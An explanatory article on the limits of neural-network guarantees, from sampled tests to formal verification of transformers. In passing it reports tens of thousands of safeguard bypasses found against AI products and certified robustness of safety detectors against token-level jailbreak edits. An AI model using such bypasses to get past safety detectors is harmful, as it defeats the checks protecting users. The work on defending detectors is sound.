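# What tests on a finite set of prompts can and cannot guarantee about a neural network

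## What kinds of guarantee can be given for a neural network?

A guarantee about a neural network is a statement about how the network will behave, together with grounds for believing it. Guarantees are hard to give because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs on the training examples are mostly right. People cannot tell by reading the finished weights what the network will do on an input that nobody has tried. So developers run tests, and then they, their customers or a regulator must decide how far the results apply beyond the tested inputs. A certificate is a recorded statement about the model's behaviour, along with evidence that an outsider can check.

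In practice, a system that passes its tests can still behave badly in many ways. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, calls a system robust if it keeps behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. It also cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products, all of which the developers had presumably tested.

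### Prompts, tokens and activations

A language model takes a prompt, which is the text that a user or program sends, and processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has exactly one reply, and "the model fails on this prompt" means that this reply is bad. Otherwise the same prompt can lead to different replies, and the statement has to be about the probability of a bad one.

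Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of blocks. TinyLlama, a small open model that Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, takes apart block by block, has 22 of them. At each token position the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers, and each block adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running vector is called the residual stream, and after the last block the model turns it into next-token probabilities. Researchers can save these vectors while the model runs on chosen prompts. The saved vectors, called recorded activations or traces, are exact for those runs, but a different prompt produces different ones.

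### Distributions and shifts

A probability distribution over prompts assigns each possible prompt a probability of turning up, and these probabilities add up to 1. A uniform distribution makes every prompt equally likely, which simplifies the mathematics but poorly matches what people type. The failure rate, or risk, is the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn from a stated distribution. Independent sampling means drawing each test prompt from the same distribution without regard to the others, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent draws.

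A distribution shift occurs when the prompts in use follow a different distribution from the prompts in the test. Suppose a bank tests an assistant on questions from its existing customers and then opens accounts for students. New questions arrive, but the right answer to any given question stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If the bank instead changes its overdraft fee, customers keep asking the old questions but some of the right answers change, which is called conditional shift. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. An example for a spam filter is when the amount of spam doubles but the spam reads the same as before.

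### Four statements

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, and let "OK(x)" mean that the network's output on input x meets the requirement, whatever the requirement is. Four different things can then go by the name of guarantee:

1. For every x in X, OK(x).
2. For every x′ within distance r of a given input x, OK(x′).
3. For x drawn from a distribution D, the probability of OK(x) is at least 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ.
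4. For every prompt on the list x₁, …, xₙ, OK(xᵢ).

A proof of the all-inputs statement or the nearby-inputs statement is a worst-case guarantee, because a single exception anywhere in the set would make the statement false. The set of changed inputs within distance r of x is called the perturbation set, and the usual requirement on it is local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a classifier as locally robust at x if the class with the highest score is the same for every input in the perturbation set as for x itself. This definition doesn't require that class to be correct, so someone has to check the output at x separately. For example, a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and still does so after every small change to the picture, is locally robust at that picture.

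The distributional statement contains two probabilities. ε is the share of traffic on which the model may fail, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample led to a false bound. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing such statements, gives the example that a model's response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. To support this statement, a tester draws N prompts independently, counts the k safe responses, and uses N and k to compute an interval that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. The δ is needed only because the tester estimates the probability from a sample instead of computing it exactly.

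The list statement has the same logical form as the all-inputs statement, with the list in place of X. It is as certain as any statement in the field, but it covers only the prompts on the list. A certificate whose numbers are measured on a finite list of prompts is an empirical certificate. The default prompt set for Andric's TinyLlama certificates has four short prompts, totaling 90 tokens, and Andric states explicitly that the certificates do not extend to unseen inputs.

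Evaluators often publish a benchmark score as one percentage without saying whether it describes the list of questions tested or the distribution they represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two have different error bars because generalized accuracy has extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

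### What a statement covers, and how anyone knows it

The scope of a statement is the set of inputs, or the distribution, it is about. Its evidence is how someone established it: by a proof, by checking every case, or by inference from a sample. Proofs do not correspond strictly to claims of "always", or samples to claims of "usually". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as types of formal guarantee, though a confidence interval is a form of evidence for a probabilistic claim. It also says that testing provides no formal guarantees, which is true of ordinary testing but not of a test that checks every case.

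In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) tested every input their networks could receive. They trained the networks for a collision-avoidance task, choosing a manoeuvre from the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In front of each network they put a layer that rounds every input to the nearest point on a grid. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 inputs. Running all of them took 0.384 seconds for the smaller network and 0.866 seconds for the larger. Any safety rule about the network's outputs can then be checked against the results. The guarantee holds only for the network with the rounding layer in front. One of the rules concerns only 60 of the grid points, about 0.007% of them, so a valid worst-case guarantee can still cover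 very few inputs.

Statements about how often a network fails over a distribution of inputs can also be proved. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) compares three ways of calculating how often a small collision-avoidance network breaks a safety rule when its inputs are uniformly distributed. An exact method gave 1.43%, after 8 hours and 46 minutes on a more powerful machine. The paper's own method proved after an hour that the rate was between 1.12% and 1.75%. A sampling method took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61%, at 99.9% confidence. All three results concern the same network and input distribution, and differ only in the kind of evidence behind them. Sampling was not always faster, since the paper's method had already proved an upper bound of 2.92% after ten seconds. But this network has only five inputs, while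 a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the networks on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, showed an accuracy of 0.9992 on average. The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number and used that to write a shorter proof, which needs roughly four million times less arithmetic. It guarantees an accuracy of 0.9531 on average. This figure is lower because the proof has to assume the worst wherever it skips a detail. A bound of this kind, which is never more favourable than the truth, is called sound.

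A proof can cover as little as a single prompt. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt meets a requirement. Their program follows the most probable replies first, checks each finished one, and adds up the probability of those that pass. This total is the lower bound, and adding the probability not yet explored gives the upper bound. They then did this for randomly drawn prompts and concluded, at 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, on every task and model they tried. The 42% figure combines proved bounds for each prompt with random sampling of prompts.

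| Inputs covered | Proof | Check of every case | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Possible for some small networks | Jia and Rinard: 860,672 grid points | Can refute the statement, cannot establish it |
| All inputs in a region | Local robustness proofs | Jia and Rinard: the 60 grid points under one safety rule | Can refute the statement, cannot establish it |
| Most inputs from a distribution | Boetius and colleagues: rule broken on 1.12% to 1.75% of inputs | Gross and colleagues: accuracy of 0.9992 over 16.8 million inputs | Rule broken on at most 3.61% of inputs, at 99.9% confidence |
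| Prompts on a list | Wadhwa and colleagues: bounds on the replies to one prompt | Andric: errors measured on four prompts | A random part of the list, as evidence about the rest |

### A model with 65,536 inputs

Suppose a model takes strings of sixteen 0s and 1s as input and errs on 16 of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible strings. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random, each draw misses the bad inputs with probability 4,095/4,096, so the probability that the test finds no errors is (4,095/4,096)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%.

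Under uniform inputs the failure rate is 16/65,536, about 0.024%. If those 16 inputs come to make up half of all requests, perhaps because someone found and shared them, the failure rate rises to 50%, about two thousand times higher. The model's weights and the correct answers are unchanged, so this is pure covariate shift.

The all-inputs statement was false from the start. Running all 65,536 inputs would have exposed the 16 errors immediately, and Jia and Rinard ran thirteen times as many inputs in under a second.

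For the nearby-inputs statement, let the region around an input be the input itself and the 16 strings that differ from it in one digit. Each bad input is in 17 regions, so at most 272 regions contain one of the 16 bad inputs. For more than 99.5% of inputs, the statement "the model is correct throughout this region" is therefore true and could be proved. It stays true when the traffic changes, but it doesn't help people who send any of the 16 bad inputs.

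The sample of 1,000 inputs, which produced no failures, supports the distributional statement that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.3% for uniformly drawn inputs. This is also true both before and after the traffic changes. Without the qualifier "for uniformly drawn inputs", the statement would be wrong by a factor of more than 160 after the change, when half of requests fail. Ten requests from the new traffic would almost certainly have exposed the error, since the chance of all ten missing the bad inputs is 1 in 1,024.

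The list statement, that the model was correct on those 1,000 inputs, also remains true as long as the weights and the software stay the same. The shift invalidated only the inference from "we tested it" to "it will work for our users", which was not part of any of these statements.

Something close to this happened in 1994 with Intel's Pentium processor, which got certain divisions wrong. Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely and estimated 1 error in 9 billion divisions, or one every 27,000 years for an average spreadsheet user. IBM Research (1994) simulated the arithmetic that spreadsheets do. Subtracting 1.1 from 4.1, for instance, leaves a long run of 1s in the chip's binary result, which triggered the fault, whereas an exact 3.0 would not. IBM estimated 1 error in 100 million divisions, or one every 24 days, though it admitted that its inputs were rough. The change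 of distribution accounts for only a factor of 90 in the gap between 27,000 years and 24 days. The rest comes from IBM counting 4.2 million divisions a day where Intel had assumed 1,000.

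## What does a worst-case proof cover, and how far do such proofs reach?

Jia and Rinard could run every input because their rounding layer reduced the number of distinct inputs to fewer than a million. Most networks have far too many inputs for that, so a proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. The usual method, bound propagation, starts from the range of each input and works out the range of values each operation can produce, through to the output. If every value in the final range meets the requirement, so does every output the network can produce from those inputs.

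Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The simplest kind of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, takes three steps:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
3. The sum lies in [0, 2].

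The true range is [0, 1], because y is the absolute value of x. For y to reach 2, both terms would have to equal 1, which needs x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each term separately and ignores that both terms share the same x. Its upper bound of 2 is still sound, but it is too loose to prove a true statement such as "y never exceeds 1.5".

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. For each operation, it stores one straight line that stays above the result and another that stays below. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, the x terms cancel, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Neither term can be negative, so the method gives the correct range, [0, 1].

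Linear relaxation doesn't always give the exact maximum. The largest value of z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. Linear relaxation needs a line below ReLU(x − 0.5), and any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice, a = 0.25, gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is still too high. Branch and bound splits the range at 0 and treats each part separately. For x below 0, both terms are zero. For x above 0, ReLU(x) is x, and a = 0.5 gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5.

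One split was enough here, but a real network can have many thousands of ReLUs, and each split can double the number of cases. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means every known method takes exponentially long on the worst problems.

### What the verification tools can prove

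The best tools combine all of these techniques. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, searches for the slopes that give the tightest result, and splits the problem where the bounds remain too loose. It won the field's annual competition in 2026, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool could solve a problem by proving the requirement or by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

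The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. In some problems for the largest network, an image classifier, only one pixel could change. Some image generators had tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs that could vary. The image-classifying transformers were much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their predicted class had to stay the same when every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its full range.

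The 1,080 language problems made up almost a third of the total, but their networks have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 numbers as input. A separate language model converts each sentence into those 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover that step.

The 94% is also not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who propose the problems choose them to separate good tools from better ones. For the image transformers, they removed the images that a basic method could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

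The tools also made mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" currently comes with nothing to check, so an outsider has to trust the software. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for the tools to produce proofs that a second program could check.

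### Why attention is hard to bound

The attention part of a transformer block consists of several heads that work side by side. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the token there, and a key vector and a value vector from every token it can look at. It then computes

score of token j = query · key j / √d

where the dot stands for the dot product and d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

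A dot product is hard to bound tightly because it multiplies numbers that can both vary. If q and k each lie in [−1, 1], the standard linear upper bound on their product is q − k + 1 (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*). At q = 1 and k = −1, this bound is 3, though the product is −1. A second bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1.

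The lower of the two bounds is always valid, but it is not linear, and the number of cases grows rapidly from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues rewrite "the lower of the two" using a ReLU, which existing methods can relax. This gave tighter results on most of their 1,400 test problems, all with fairly small models that classify a text's sentiment. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each score is a sum of 64 such products.

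Many people blame the softmax for the difficulty. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the culprit is the product of query and key. Ataei asks how far a head's output can move in one chosen direction when the tokens vary within given sets. If the query is fixed, there is an efficient exact answer. Write sⱼ for the score of token j and hⱼ for its value along the chosen direction. The output is greater than a number t exactly when

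Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − t) > 0

When the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximize each term separately and then look for the t at which the total falls to zero. A list of allowed token substitutions is also manageable, even if the query token can change, because we can try each version of that token in turn.

If the query varies over a continuous range, the terms no longer separate, because the query appears in all of them. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard, even with only two tokens whose coordinates vary within intervals. Once the scores can move by more than a trivial amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute.

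Ataei also gives a new approximate method, whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed change, and compares it on every head of GPT-2 small with CROWN, the linear relaxation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. The new bound was tighter on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN handles one operation at a time and adds up the worst case of each, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. The same mistake gave [0, 2] above. So when CROWN fails to certify a head, we can't tell whether the head is fragile or the bound is just too loose. Ataei's comparison covers only single heads and changes to their input vectors, so it doesn't yet prove anything about the text GPT-2 produces.

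### One number for the whole network

A Lipschitz constant is a cheaper route to a guarantee. If L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, and the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, then no change smaller than

m / (L√2)

can alter the answer, with both input and output changes measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. One run of the network gives m, so once L is known the certificate costs almost nothing. For a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' own constants. (Andric's BlockCert combines the errors of separate blocks in a similar way.) Brau and colleagues point out that this product usually comes out far too large, which makes the certified radius tiny.

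Dot-product attention, however, has no finite L that covers all inputs. For example, a head might receive two tokens that are single numbers, 0 and M, and use each token itself as its query, key and value. At the first position the query is 0, so both scores are 0 and the output is the plain average, M/2. Raising the first token slightly, from 0 to e, raises the second token's score to eM, which shifts attention towards that token and increases the output by about e(2 + M²)/4. The head magnifies the change 25.5 times when M = 10 and about 2,500 times when M = 100, and a large enough M makes this factor exceed any proposed L.

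Most transformers normalize the vectors before attention, which bounds M. But with the usual settings, normalization can itself magnify changes to a vector whose entries are nearly equal by a factor of about 300.

Transformers can be redesigned to have a finite Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and limited the size of the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. At that bound, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, and adding so small an amount to an ordinary number doesn't change what a computer stores.

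The model isn't as sensitive as its bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The bound is so large because it compounds the worst cases of many components. The method did much better on a small image classifier, where a network with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8, at about 45%, and kept more of its accuracy under attack. So far, no language model at this scale has had both a useful bound and competitive performance.

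### A region with one prompt in it

All these methods need inputs that vary continuously, and prompts don't. The usual workaround is to vary the embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first block. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every number in every embedding change by up to a radius r and check whether a given attention head still attends most to the same token. In the first layer, they write the difference between two tokens' attention scores as a polynomial in the changes and bound it from above. The attention target is certified if the bounds show that the original token outscores every other token across the whole region.

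Zhang and colleagues tried this on heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified both as duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of a repeated token. They tested 60 prompts with a repeated name. At r = 0.0005, they certified head 0.10 on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on only one. At r = 0.001, they certified head 0.10 on 57 and head 0.1 on none. At r = 0.002, certification failed for both heads.

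Zhang and colleagues present this as a gap of 98 percentage points that nobody could see by inspecting single inputs. That somewhat overstates how much was hidden. Head 0.1 attended to the expected token on only 36 of the 60 prompts before any change, so 40 of the 98 points were visible from the start. The other 58 may reflect a fragile head, a loose bound or both.

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier blocks by a linear function around the prompt, and then have to allow for the approximation error. They derive a closed-form bound on this error, but in practice they use an estimate from sampled perturbations, multiplied by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2 from end to end). On a small four-layer transformer, the closed-form bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

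They call all their results sound and report finding no counterexamples in a search of 450 cases. But a sample can miss the worst perturbation, and doubling the estimate doesn't rule out an error three times the original estimate. The first-layer results are proofs, but the end-to-end results rely on this estimate, so they are inferences from a sample.

For reworded prompts, the proof adds nothing to running the original prompt once. The region it covers contains infinitely many sets of vectors, but only the one in the middle corresponds to text that a user could type. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the region would have to be roughly 14 to 33 times wider to include even one prompt with a different token. The proof does cover small numerical disturbances, such as rounding errors in the embeddings.

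A larger region can be built around actual rewordings. Zhang and colleagues also did this for BERT-tiny, a very small language model, by certifying over the region spanned by each set of five paraphrases. Two heads had both looked perfectly stable in the small region, but across three paraphrase sets, the certified rate was 43–57% for one and 0–57% for the other. The language problems in VNN-COMP use a similar region, a box around the vectors for a sentence and its altered versions.

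This region is more relevant, but five paraphrases are very easy to run through the network directly. The proof also covers sentences that nobody wrote down, provided their vectors fall inside the region, and somebody still has to check this for each new sentence.

### Averaging over random edits

Randomized smoothing works directly with tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply it to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to flag harmful requests. The smoothed detector makes many copies of a prompt, replacing each token in each copy with a mask with probability β. It then averages the original detector's scores for the copies and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

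Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all d of those positions, and then it no longer matters what the attacker put there. The original and the altered prompt can therefore lead to different scores only in the remaining cases, whose probability is 1 − βᵈ. If the average score for the original is p, then

average score for the altered prompt ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

This holds for any detector, however complicated, because the argument uses only the noise.

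The inequality is hard to satisfy. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.000046. With these values, p must be above 0.99 to certify two changed tokens and above 0.9999 to certify four. Certifying five is impossible because p would have to exceed 1.

Showing that an average is so close to 1 takes many samples. Chen and colleagues used one million noisy copies for each of 50 harmful prompts, or 50 million detector runs per configuration. When they recalculated some results as if they had used only 10,000 copies per prompt, the average radius for masking fell from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

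With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with a variant that swaps in random tokens. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, two substitutions can produce about 475 billion different prompts, all of them real prompts, unlike the vectors around an embedding. But the radius counts changes position by position, so inserting one word at the beginning exceeds it by shifting every later token one place.

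A much larger radius might not be desirable, because the detector would have to flag some requests that had become harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one can change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request could lose its harmful meaning.

The guarantee depends on a low threshold, at which the system flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius dropped to zero. For masking, this follows from the inequality, since even one changed token would then require p to be above 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. They chose the low threshold by trying the detector on a set of harmless prompts, and they warn that this isn't an independent estimate of how often it will raise false alarms elsewhere. Although the guarantee against attackers is a theorem, finding out whether the detector is usable at that threshold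 takes ordinary testing.

The theorem also requires p. Chen and colleagues use the sample to compute a standard 99% lower confidence limit for p (the Clopper–Pearson bound), separately for each prompt. If each of the 50 limits had the full 1% risk of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong limit would be about 40%.

### Certified accuracy depends on the test set

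Researchers usually summarize their local proofs with one figure, certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues define it as the fraction of test samples that the network classifies correctly and for which a given radius is certified. Ladner and colleagues report it for an image classifier that gets 83.54% of 10,000 test images right. At a radius of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 66.04%, which means that α,β-CROWN proved 6,604 separate local statements. The tool ran out of time on another 658 images, and finishing them could have raised the figure to 72.62% at most.

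Each of the 6,604 proofs is a worst-case guarantee, but none covers a new image. Expecting about 66% of new images to pass as well means treating the test images as a random sample of the images to come. This is the same inference people make from an ordinary test score, but with a stricter definition of a pass. If the new images are all night-time photographs, certified accuracy may be much lower, even though the original proofs will still be correct.

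The same goes for language models. Head 0.10's 95% at r = 0.001 means 57 out of 60 prompts, all of which Zhang and colleagues constructed to one pattern. When they also tried 30 sequences whose last token repeats the first, both heads passed the test of whether the attention target stays fixed, including head 0.1, which had passed on one of 60 prompts. This suggests that the rate depends on both the head and the prompts.

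Chen and colleagues showed this even more clearly by writing each harmful request five times in a row. With β = 0.25 and random token swaps, the average certified radius of a detector based on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 1.06 to 6.62 tokens. The longer prompts gave the same detector more chances to identify the harmful part.

### Proofs about average accuracy

Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy over an entire distribution, without using a test set. Their transformers pick the largest of four numbers, and the distribution is uniform over all 16.8 million possible sequences. The shorter proof, which guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy, relies on how the networks do the task. Attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size, and grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to into the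 output.

Given this structure, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all such sequences made from the numbers in a sequence with more different numbers, it is right on that sequence too. The computation then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64³) instead of the fourth power (64⁴).

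Gross and colleagues then tried proofs that need less than cubic computation, and the guarantee fell to 70.2%. These proofs save work by finding the worst case of each part of the network separately, even where two parts depend on the same number. One part may then get its worst value from a 5 and the other from a 60, although in any real sequence both would use the same number. The bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) was loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving the average of one part into the other before separating them. Without this step, the guarantee is only 34.9%.

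A worst-case proof can also greatly overestimate the combined effect of small errors. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the whole product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combine in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the resulting accuracy guarantee worthless.

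Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network, and without an explanation, a proof has to assume that they do. The networks they studied had a single layer and no MLP. For larger networks, they suggest that researchers might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would improve the numbers but would no longer be a worst-case proof.

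Unlike certified accuracy, the 95.3% involves no test set and no sampling error. But like the failure rate of the model with 65,536 inputs, it holds only for uniformly drawn inputs. The method extends to other distributions once someone specifies them. That is easy for four numbers between 0 and 63, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people will send to a language model, so developers have to work from samples.

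## What does a certificate computed from recorded activations establish?

Andric's method, BlockCert, uses the activations that a language model computes on a handful of prompts. For each transformer block, it builds an explicit surrogate that outsiders can inspect and edit, and issues a certificate of how closely the surrogate matched the original block on those activations. A theorem then turns the certificates for single blocks into a bound for the whole model. The certificates are reliable for the recorded activations and the theorem is correct, but the bound it gives for TinyLlama depends on constants that nobody has shown to be valid.

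### From recording to certificate

For one block, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the original model on the chosen prompts and save the vectors that enter and leave the block.
2. Build the surrogate by storing the block's weights, masks and positional tables as plain arrays, which a short Python program applies in a fixed order.
3. Feed the saved inputs to the surrogate and compare its outputs with the saved ones.
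4. Write the results into a certificate, together with the thresholds and a SHA-256 hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. Publish everything, so that a third party can recompute the hashes and the results and see whether they match.

For the token at position t of prompt p, let x be the vector that the original block produced and x̂ the surrogate's version. The error is the length of the difference:

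e(p, t) = ‖x̂ − x‖

The certificate contains the largest error over all recorded tokens, ε, and the mean error. It also contains three coverage figures. Activation coverage is

(number of tokens with e(p, t) ≤ τ) / (number of tokens)

for a small threshold τ, for which Andric gives 0.01 as an example. Path coverage is the share of tokens for which every discrete decision inside the block, such as which positions the attention may look at, comes out exactly the same. For loss coverage, the surrogate takes the place of its original in the full model. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a bad prediction has a high loss. Loss coverage is

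(original loss on tokens whose loss changes by at most 0.001) / (original loss on all tokens)

where 0.001 is again an example. A block counts as certified if its activation coverage is at least 0.94 and its loss coverage at least 0.9.

This rule ignores ε, so up to 6% of the tokens can have errors of any size as long as loss coverage stays high enough. Loss coverage also falls very little when the surrogate fails on tokens that the original model predicted well, because those tokens contribute little to either sum. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 3 and one has a loss of 0.01. If the surrogate's prediction of that one token is completely wrong, loss coverage is still 297/297.01, or 0.99997.

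All 22 TinyLlama blocks passed, with the lowest average activation coverage, 0.945, at block 15. Besides the four default prompts, Andric used ten "stress" prompts, 251 tokens in all, which include legal text, poetry and code. On one stress prompt containing a cluster of safety-related trigger phrases, block 15's activation coverage was only about 0.91. The block would have failed on that prompt alone, but the rule uses the average. Loss coverage at block 15 was 1.0 on every stress prompt, so the errors hardly affected the model's predictions.

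### The surrogate is a copy

In all of these experiments, the surrogate has the same architecture and weights as the original block, so every error would be zero on every prompt if the arithmetic were exact and the Python program had no bugs.

The errors come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in standard double precision can come out as 0 if the computer works from left to right and as 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two programs that implement the same block will therefore usually give slightly different outputs. On GPT-2 small the mean error was about 0.0000002, and on TinyLlama it was in the thousandths or hundredths for the blocks that Andric examined most closely.

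So a high coverage figure here means that a second implementation agrees with the first. This is worth testing because a wrong mask or a misplaced positional table would show up immediately. But as Andric says, it isn't evidence that anyone has understood the block. Agreement between the implementations also explains the result for the whole model, where a TinyLlama assembled from all 22 copies had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 253.1618 on the stress prompts, within 0.00006 of the original's.

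Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A replay of such a network on one machine could match the recorded activations exactly while the same weights misbehave on another.

### Four lines from blocks to the whole model

Let xᵢ be the vectors that enter block i in the original model, and x̂ᵢ those that enter it in the stitched model, which consists entirely of surrogates. Write Bᵢ for the original block, B̂ᵢ for the surrogate, and dᵢ for the distance ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖. Then

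dᵢ₊₁ = ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖

≤ ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ) − B̂ᵢ(xᵢ)‖ + ‖B̂ᵢ(xᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖

≤ Lᵢ · dᵢ + εᵢ

and since both models start from the same input, d₀ = 0, which gives for a model with three blocks

d₃ ≤ ε₀L₁L₂ + ε₁L₂ + ε₂

For any number of blocks, each block adds its own error εᵢ, and every later block can multiply that error by up to its Lipschitz constant. If every Lipschitz constant Lᵢ is at most 1, the total error is at most the sum of the εᵢ.

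Andric's theorem assumes that the error bound εᵢ holds for every possible vector, and that both versions of each block have the constant Lᵢ everywhere. The derivation needs much less. The term ‖B̂ᵢ(xᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖ compares the two blocks at xᵢ, the block's input in the original model. BlockCert records exactly these inputs, so the measured error is enough for a recorded prompt.

The other term is harder to bound because it compares the surrogate at x̂ᵢ with the surrogate at xᵢ, and x̂ᵢ is not among the original model's recorded activations. Lᵢ must limit how much the surrogate magnifies the difference between x̂ᵢ and xᵢ, and replaying single blocks on recorded inputs gives no information about that.

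Someone could measure the magnification by running the stitched model on the same prompts and saving the x̂ᵢ. But that run also produces the final difference between the two models, so a bound on it would be unnecessary. The theorem would be useful for prompts that nobody has run, but the εᵢ haven't been measured on those prompts either.

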